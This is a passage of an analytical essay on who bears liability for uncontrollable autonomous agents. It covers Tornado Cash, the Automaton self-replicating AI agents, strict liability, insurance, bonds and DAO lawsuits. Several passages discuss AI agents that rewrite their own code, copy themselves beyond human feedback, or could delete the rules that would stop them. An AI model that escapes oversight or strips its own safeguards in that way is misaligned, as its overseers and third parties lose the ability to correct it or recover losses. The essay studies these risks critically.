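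The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 (Crypto Valley Journal, *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, 2026). This made it illegal for Americans to use the service. GitHub, a website that hosts software, removed the project's code, and Circle froze the USDC held at the sanctioned addresses. Hu and Fangting expect people to contain feral agents in much the same way, but these measures did not stop Tornado Cash's pools from running.

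A group of users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The sanctions law allowed it to block foreign "property", but the court held that contracts nobody can alter aren't property. Owners can normally keep other people from using their property, but nobody could do that with these contracts. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

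The court was only interpreting an existing law, and Congress could pass a new one that covers unalterable software. The ruling also creates a problem for libertarians who defend such services by appealing to property rights. If nobody owns the contracts, shutting them down wouldn't take them from an owner. They would have to appeal to the users' liberty instead, as Mill does when he objects to bans on alcohol.

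Meanwhile, prosecutors pursued the people who built the service. In August 2025, a jury convicted Roman Storm, another co-founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to operate a money transmitting business. According to the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025), the business moved more than $1 billion in dirty money. The jury couldn't agree on the two more serious charges, which concerned money laundering and evading sanctions.

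Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and she heard arguments in April 2026. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that she had not ruled by late August. She set a 26 April 2027 retrial on the other two charges, which together carry a maximum sentence of 40 years.

Prosecutors say that Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm profited from money laundering, while his lawyers say that his work was lawful and that Tornado Cash never took custody of users' money (yyctrader, *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*). His lawyers have also cited a recent Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox isn't responsible for customers who pirate music. The DeFi Education Fund, a campaign group, warns that if the conviction stands, the government could prosecute any developer whose code other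 people misuse. In February 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to protect developers from such prosecutions.

Storm may be responsible for the pools even though he had no power to stop them, just as someone who lights a fire he can't put out may be to blame for lighting it. What he knew at the time and what he did afterwards both matter a great deal. After the developers gave up control of the pools, they could still decide whether to promote the service and run a website that made it easy to use. A developer who publishes code and has no further involvement has a better defence than one who keeps earning money from it after learning that thieves use it.

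### Buterin and Wen on agents that earn their keep

On 17 February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton on X, calling it the first AI able to pay its own way, improve itself and copy itself with no human involved. CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* quotes the post. Automaton gives a language model a crypto wallet and a rented computer, and leaves it to pay its own bills.

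Buterin replied two days later in a post that ForkLog reproduced in *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. He began with "Bro, this is wrong" and said he thought "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" was bad for the world.

Feedback distance seems to mean how much an AI does before a person sees the results and can correct it. The distance is short if an assistant shows you a draft before sending it, and much longer if an agent writes to strangers, collects their money and rewrites its own code while nobody is watching. Buterin thinks that a long feedback distance mostly produces "slop" for now, but will increase the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome" once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous.

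Wen's project relies on voluntary use to address this. According to the description of Conway Research's *Automaton*, an agent can survive only by "honest work that others voluntarily pay for". An agent that runs low on money switches to a cheaper model, and one that runs out stops, so paying customers provide a kind of feedback. But the people who get an agent's junk email aren't its customers, so they can't stop it by refusing to pay.

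Besides relying on customers, Automaton gives every agent three fixed rules, which the agent passes on to any copies it makes. The first forbids harming anyone, even if the agent would otherwise run out of money. The second requires it to create real value, and the third forbids deception. The agent's creator can also inspect every change the agent makes to itself. The rules put Wen's position much closer to the consent argument than to the sufficiency claim, because they show that he thinks harm to other people matters.

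The rules may not work, because a language model can misunderstand an instruction and anyone can delete the rules from the public code before launching an agent. Under the third rule, agents also "owe nothing to strangers", and obeying strangers "is not a virtue". This is sensible protection against people who try to trick an agent, as they did in the Spore.fun experiment, but it also applies to a stranger who asks an agent to stop emailing her. The rule against harm should protect her, provided the agent recognises that it is harming her.

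Buterin also complained that the agents weren't really sovereign, because they ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Either company could have cut them off, and it seems Wen could have too. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen claimed that thousands of agents were running. He was buying server credits $1,000 at a time, which the agents used up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. Some agents may have been earning money, but Wen was evidently still paying for many of them.

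Wen argued in the same interview that it is safer to develop such agents in public, where people can see what they do, than in private. Public development does let outsiders find problems that a company might hide, but seeing a problem shortens the feedback distance only if somebody can then do something about it.

Buterin did not call for anyone to block Automaton. In Particle.news' *Vitalik Buterin Affirms Ethereum’s Neutrality, Defends His Right to Criticize*, he says that Ethereum is open to all builders and that criticising an application isn't censorship. Someone can consistently think that Wen should be free to build his agents and that he shouldn't build them. But if an agent were unstoppable, Buterin would have to persuade its maker before the launch, because afterwards even a maker who agreed with him couldn't switch it off.

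## Whether liability, insurance and bonds can repair the consent argument

A libertarian who accepts that users can't consent on behalf of outsiders may still be able to save most of the consent argument by requiring deployers to pay for every harm their services do to third parties. Anyone could then launch a service, however hard it is to stop, without a regulator's approval, and nobody would have to bear losses for a stranger's benefit.

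For the translation agent, this would work much like Pigou's tax of $150 per use, except that the deployer would collect the money by raising its price and pay it to the victims.

### Paying without being at fault

*A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973), by the libertarian American law professor Richard Epstein, defends a rule under which you pay for an accident if you caused it, however careful you were. Under a negligence rule, you pay only if you failed to take reasonable care.

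Epstein discusses *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), in which a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm. The ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The crew had acted sensibly, since the ship might have sunk at sea, but the court still made the shipping company pay. Epstein points out that the company would have borne the loss if it had owned the dock, so it shouldn't escape the loss just because somebody else owned the dock.

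Epstein also thinks that people can cause harm by creating a dangerous condition, even if they are far away when somebody gets hurt. This fits a deployer who launches an agent and leaves it to run. Under his rule, testing the agent thoroughly would not give the deployer a defence.

Rothbard also rejects negligence, but he makes it much harder for victims to win. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), he argues that they must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant invaded their person or property, whereas civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. He doesn't accept statistical correlation as proof of causation.

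Suppose 100 people in a town would lose money to fraud this year anyway, and a careless agent causes another 50 frauds. If nobody can tell the cases apart, the chance that the agent caused any one victim's loss is only one in three. None of the 150 victims can win, even under the ordinary civil standard, so the deployer pays nothing. A court could instead make the deployer pay every victim a third of their loss, which would come to the right total if the losses were equal. Rothbard could correctly object that most of the money would go to people the agent never harmed, but under his rule the 50 people it did harm would get nothing.

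The repair needs five things:

- The victim can find out whom to sue.
- The defendant has enough money to pay.
- The victim can prove that the service caused the harm.
- Money can make the harm good.
- A court can reach the defendant or the defendant's assets.

An ordinary company usually meets these conditions for ordinary losses, but the deployer of an uncontrollable service may fail any of them. Scott Shambaugh, for example, didn't know who was running the agent that attacked him. Compensation can replace $500 lost to fraud but not a life, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no working court to award it.

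### Users and bystanders

Some legal scholars who aren't defending the consent argument also distinguish users from outsiders. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, asks which rules would lead people to take the right amount of care. A client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool has chosen to rely on it and can decide how far to trust it. Having to bear any losses would give the client a reason to use the tool carefully. But a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car, or a patient who doesn't know that an AI tool read their scan, can't take care in the same way, so leaving the loss with them wouldn't prevent any accidents.

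Herbosch therefore thinks that involuntary victims should have a claim against both the developer and whoever chose to rely on the agent, such as the doctor. The developer's liability would be strict, but the doctor's would depend on how fully the developer had explained the agent's limits. Someone who launches a translation agent for the public is closer to Herbosch's developer than to the doctor.

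If developers can't predict what a complex system will do, they can't fully inform the people who buy it. Herbosch therefore favours strict liability to voluntary users too in such cases, reduced if the user was careless. This protects users more than the libertarian repair, which leaves them to bear the risks they accepted.

Kim's position in *Adhesive Terms and Liability for AI Agents* is closer to a libertarian's. Companies increasingly use terms of service to shift liability to their users. Kim would let companies set rules for how people use their products and apply some of those terms when a user is harmed. But Kim would hold companies strictly liable for harm to third parties, who never agreed to the terms.

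Herbosch raises a difficulty for any rule that makes deployers pay for all the harm their agents cause. An agent can also benefit outsiders, who don't pay for the benefit. For example, one version of the translation agent publishes free glossaries. Each use gives the user $100 and outsiders $60, but costs outsiders $150, so society gains $10. If the deployer has to pay the $150 and passes it on, no user will pay it for a $100 gain, and society loses the $10. Herbosch suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the harm in such cases. A subsidy of $60 per use would cut the extra charge to $90, so people would still use the agent, though a libertarian may object to taxing others to fund it.

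### A deployer with too little to lose

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed what happens when defendants can't pay in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is

$10 billion ÷ 1,000 = $10 million a year

But a deployer with $100 million can't lose more than that, so the deployer expects to pay

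$100 million ÷ 1,000 = $100,000 a year

A precaution that costs $1 million a year would halve the risk. It would save society $5 million a year in expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But it would save the deployer only $50,000, so a deployer who cares only about money won't buy it.

| Deployer's assets | Expected payment without the precaution | Saving from the precaution | Worth $1 million to the deployer? |
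|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | No |
| $2 billion | $2 million | $1 million | Just |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |

Even if the court applied strict liability perfectly, the first deployer would still skip the precaution. Raising the damages to $20 billion wouldn't help, because the deployer couldn't pay those either.

Negligence does slightly better here. If the court treats the precaution as reasonable care, a deployer who buys it owes nothing and so saves the whole expected payment instead of half. The precaution would then be worthwhile for a deployer with only $1 billion. But the court has to know what reasonable care is, which is difficult with a new kind of agent, and victims of a careful deployer get nothing.

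Shavell also shows that people with limited assets engage in risky activities too often. If the agent is worth $3 million a year to its deployer and customers together, it does more harm than good even with the precaution, because the $1 million precaution and $5 million of expected harm total $6 million. But a deployer that captures the full $3 million has an expected profit of $2.9 million if it launches the agent without the precaution.

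The problem also arises with rich deployers, because they can put the agent in a company that owns almost nothing. A deployer who plans to abandon the agent after launching it has good reason to do this.

### Charging for a disaster after a near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to charge for catastrophes before they happen. He is most concerned with uninsurable risks, where the harm would be so large that nobody could practically pay for it afterwards. If an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, he would let the court add punitive damages to reflect the risk of the larger harm. American courts normally award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

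Suppose the agent also has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a near miss that costs somebody $10 million. To charge the deployer for the $10 million a year of expected harm from disasters, the court would need to set punitive damages at

$10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion for each near miss

With punitive damages, a deployer with $100 million would lose everything in a near miss as well as in a disaster, so its expected payment would rise from $200,000 to about $1.1 million a year. A precaution that halves both risks would then save it $550,000 a year, much more than before but still less than the precaution costs. A deployer would need about $182 million for the precaution to be worth buying, compared with about $1.9 billion without punitive damages.

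So Weil's proposal makes the judgment-proof problem much smaller without solving it. It also relies on precautions against near misses to prevent disasters too. Some disasters may come without a near miss, and a deployer might find it cheaper to prevent only the near misses.

Courts would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. In the example, they would also have to award 100 times the victim's loss, but the US Supreme Court suggested in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that even ten times the loss would rarely be constitutional. Rothbard would presumably object that the deployer is paying for an aggression that hasn't taken place.

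### Insurance and bonds

Weil would also require developers of dangerous systems to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. An insurer able to cover the $10 billion would charge at least $10 million a year for the agent in the example, or $5 million if the deployer took the precaution. The deployer would then rightly spend $1 million on the precaution to save $5 million in premiums, and would rightly not launch the agent at all if it were worth only $3 million a year.

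The law has to make this insurance compulsory because the deployer wouldn't buy it voluntarily. Paying $10 million a year to protect $100 million from a 1-in-1,000 risk is far more than the protection is worth to the deployer.

Insurance could put a price on the lack of control. Suppose an off switch would cut the agent's expected harm from $10 million a year to $2 million. A deployer who launched the agent without one would pay about $8 million a year more in premiums. If people valued the agent's resistance to censorship at more than that, the deployer could raise the money from them. Many libertarians would prefer this to a ban, and it seems to be the best case for the repair.

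Insurance works only if the insurer can assess the risk it is covering. If the insurer can't check whether a deployer took a precaution, the premium gives the deployer no reason to take it. Insurers learn the risks of driving from millions of accidents, but they have no comparable record for agents that rewrite their own code. If many agents use the same language model, one flaw could also produce claims involving all of them at once, which might bankrupt the insurer.

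The larger problem is that an uncontrollable agent keeps running after its insurance ends, whether the deployer stops paying or the insurer cancels the policy because the agent has become more dangerous. A driver who stops paying for car insurance, by contrast, can lose the right to drive.

A bond avoids this because the deployer hands over the money before launch. Mining companies often have to post one before they dig, so that there is money to restore the land if they go bankrupt. If a bank or public body held the translation agent's bond, victims could claim against it even after the deployer had disappeared.

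A bond suits small harms better than large ones. If the 250 users who gain most from the translation agent each use it once, they impose $37,500 of costs on outsiders, and a bond of that size would cover them. For the more dangerous agent, a deployer without other assets would have to post a $2 billion bond for the $1 million precaution to be worth buying. If tying up that money cost 3% a year in lost returns, the bond would cost $60 million a year, far more than the $10 million of harm it was meant to discourage.

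A bond is also sized for the agent as it exists at launch. If the agent later moves from translation into lending, or makes a thousand copies of itself, the original bond may be far too small. The deployer could program the agent to add part of its earnings to the bond and to stop operating if the bond ran low. But an agent that can rewrite its own code might remove those rules, unless a smart contract or another part of the system that the agent can't change enforced them.

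Compulsory insurance and bonds are difficult for a strict libertarian to accept, because both forbid some launches before anybody has been harmed. Someone who launches without a bond hasn't yet aggressed against anyone, so Rothbard couldn't allow the state to stop them. But if the state waits for proof of harm, the deployer may no longer have the money to compensate the victims. Nozick could accept these requirements more easily, since he lets people forbid some risky acts if they compensate those the ban disadvantages. But a libertarian who requires a bond has given up the claim that willing users are enough to justify a launch.

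### Making the agent pay

If nobody can find the deployer, perhaps victims could sue the agent. Qu and colleagues consider giving self-sovereign agents limited legal personality, similar to the status that lets a company own property and appear in court. A court could order such an agent to stop doing something, fine it, or make it compensate a victim. The law could also require it to carry insurance or post a bond. Like a company, the agent wouldn't need feelings or human rights to have this status.

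One practical reason to pay compensation from an agent's own wallet is that the agent may copy and rewrite itself until its actions are hard to trace to any person's decision. The money in the wallet would still be available.

Deployers might use an agent to shield themselves from liability. Suppose an agent keeps the first $20,000 it earns and sends its deployer the rest, which comes to $2 million over several years. It then causes $1 million of harm. If only the agent is liable, the victims recover at most two cents for each dollar they lost, and the deployer keeps the $2 million.

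Qu and colleagues would therefore keep some liability for people who materially help deploy an agent or benefit from its deployment, especially if required safeguards are missing. They would also let authorities freeze or seize the agent's funds. A stablecoin issuer can often freeze its own coins, but seizing other cryptocurrency usually requires the private key. If the agent created the key inside a sealed enclave, a court can order the agent to pay but may have no way to enforce the order. The Tornado Cash ruling also shows that a law written for ordinary property may not cover a smart contract.

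Qu and colleagues doubt that liability would deter everyone. Launching an agent can be cheap, and some people will do it as an experiment, for ideological reasons or to cause harm. Those who launch anonymously may not expect anyone to find them. Liability would still give identifiable companies with assets a reason to be careful, but this means it works best on deployers who would probably have been fairly responsible anyway.

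### What California and the European Union have changed

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025 and, as the law firm Baker Botts notes, it took effect on 1 January 2026.

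In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee could find no defendant who had escaped liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. The committee cited a Canadian case in which Air Canada refused a discount that its chatbot had promised to a customer whose grandmother had died. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the customer $812.02 in damages and fees.

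Victims still have to prove their case under the new law, which doesn't create strict liability. Business groups worried that an earlier version of the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final version expressly lets defendants argue about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and who else was at fault. A deployer can't use "the agent did it" as a defence, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. That argument may be quite a good defence if the agent rewrites itself.

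The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) comes much closer to strict liability. It applies to products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. A manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. Any injured person can claim, including a bystander who never used the product, and the manufacturer can't use its terms of service to escape liability.

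The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. A claimant with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the defendant disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court has to presume that the product was defective or caused the damage, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. The defendant can then try to prove otherwise. Rothbard would instead presume that the defendant is not liable until the claimant proves the case.

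But many of the harms that worry critics of AI agents aren't covered:

- Only people can claim, so a company like Hugging Face couldn't.
- The damage has to be death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to property or data. Property and data used only for professional purposes don't count.
- Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

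If the translation agent mistranslated the dose on a medicine label and a patient fell ill, the patient could have a claim under the directive. The 300 outsiders who lose money to fraud probably couldn't use the directive, because losing money doesn't count as property damage. Shambaugh couldn't use it for the harm to his reputation either. He and the outsiders might still have claims under national law, which the directive leaves in place.

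If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can turn to the importer or the manufacturer's representative, and in some cases to a warehouse company, a distributor or an online platform. An anonymous agent that sells translations directly for cryptocurrency may have none of these. If nobody liable can pay, EU countries are allowed but not required to compensate victims through a national scheme. Claims generally expire ten years after a product goes on the market, and an uncontrollable agent could run for longer.

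### Suing an organisation with no owner

American courts have had to decide whom to hold responsible for a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which token holders vote on how to run a set of smart contracts. The company bZeroX ran a platform where people could bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 it handed control to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading in the United States, alleged that the founders hoped this would put the platform beyond the reach of American law.

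In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) as an association the regulator could sue. It ordered Ooki DAO to pay $643,542, stop the illegal trading and shut down its website. The judge thought closing the website might be the only way to give the order any effect.

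Nobody defended the DAO, so the court accepted the CFTC's factual claims without a trial. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said that appearing for the DAO might have meant identifying oneself as a member and risking personal liability. The judgment was against the DAO and didn't itself make the members pay. However, the CFTC (2023) says it had separately found the founders liable for the DAO's debts, partly because they were members.

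In the second case, Andrew Samuels lost money on about 132 Lido DAO tokens. Lido pools people's ether, uses it to help run Ethereum, and keeps part of the reward. One of its three founders lived in Cyprus, another lived in a remote Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, and the third's location was apparently unknown. Samuels sued the DAO and four investment firms that had bought its tokens, arguing that Lido should have registered the tokens with American regulators.

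In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a company argued that Lido was just software, so nobody could sue it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this because Samuels had described an organisation that held votes, kept a treasury and had more than 70 employees. Under California law, people who run a business together for profit can be partners without meaning to be, and each partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's debts. The judge let the case continue against three of the four firms being sued, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because there were signs that they had helped run Lido. He dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had shown little more than that it bought tokens.

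This was an early ruling on Samuels's allegations, and DL News reported that he didn't yet have to prove a partnership existed. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* mentions a similar ruling in California, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, about the group that became Ooki DAO. The cases suggest that calling something a DAO won't protect the people who run it, and that victims who can't reach the founders may be able to sue wealthy investors.

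The Ooki and Lido cases are weaker precedents for an agent that nobody runs, because Ooki's token holders could update its code and pause trading, and Lido's chose who would handle customers' ether. If a deployer launches an agent, destroys the keys and takes no share of the income, there may be no partnership to sue. The deployer may still be liable for the launch, but the victims would have to find that person first.

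The Lido ruling also gives investors a reason to stay out of decisions, since the firm that left the case was the one with no known part in governance. The EU directive may likewise encourage developers to give up control. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if the defect came from software still under its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control, so a developer who gives up that ability gains a possible defence.

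A developer's defence that its agent was not defective at launch might fail, because the European Union requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. An agent that was always likely to learn to defraud people could count as defective at launch. But if the danger came from a change that nobody could have predicted, the developer might be liable only if it could still have fixed the agent. Legislators could remove this advantage of giving up control by making developers liable for later defects even if they can no longer fix them.
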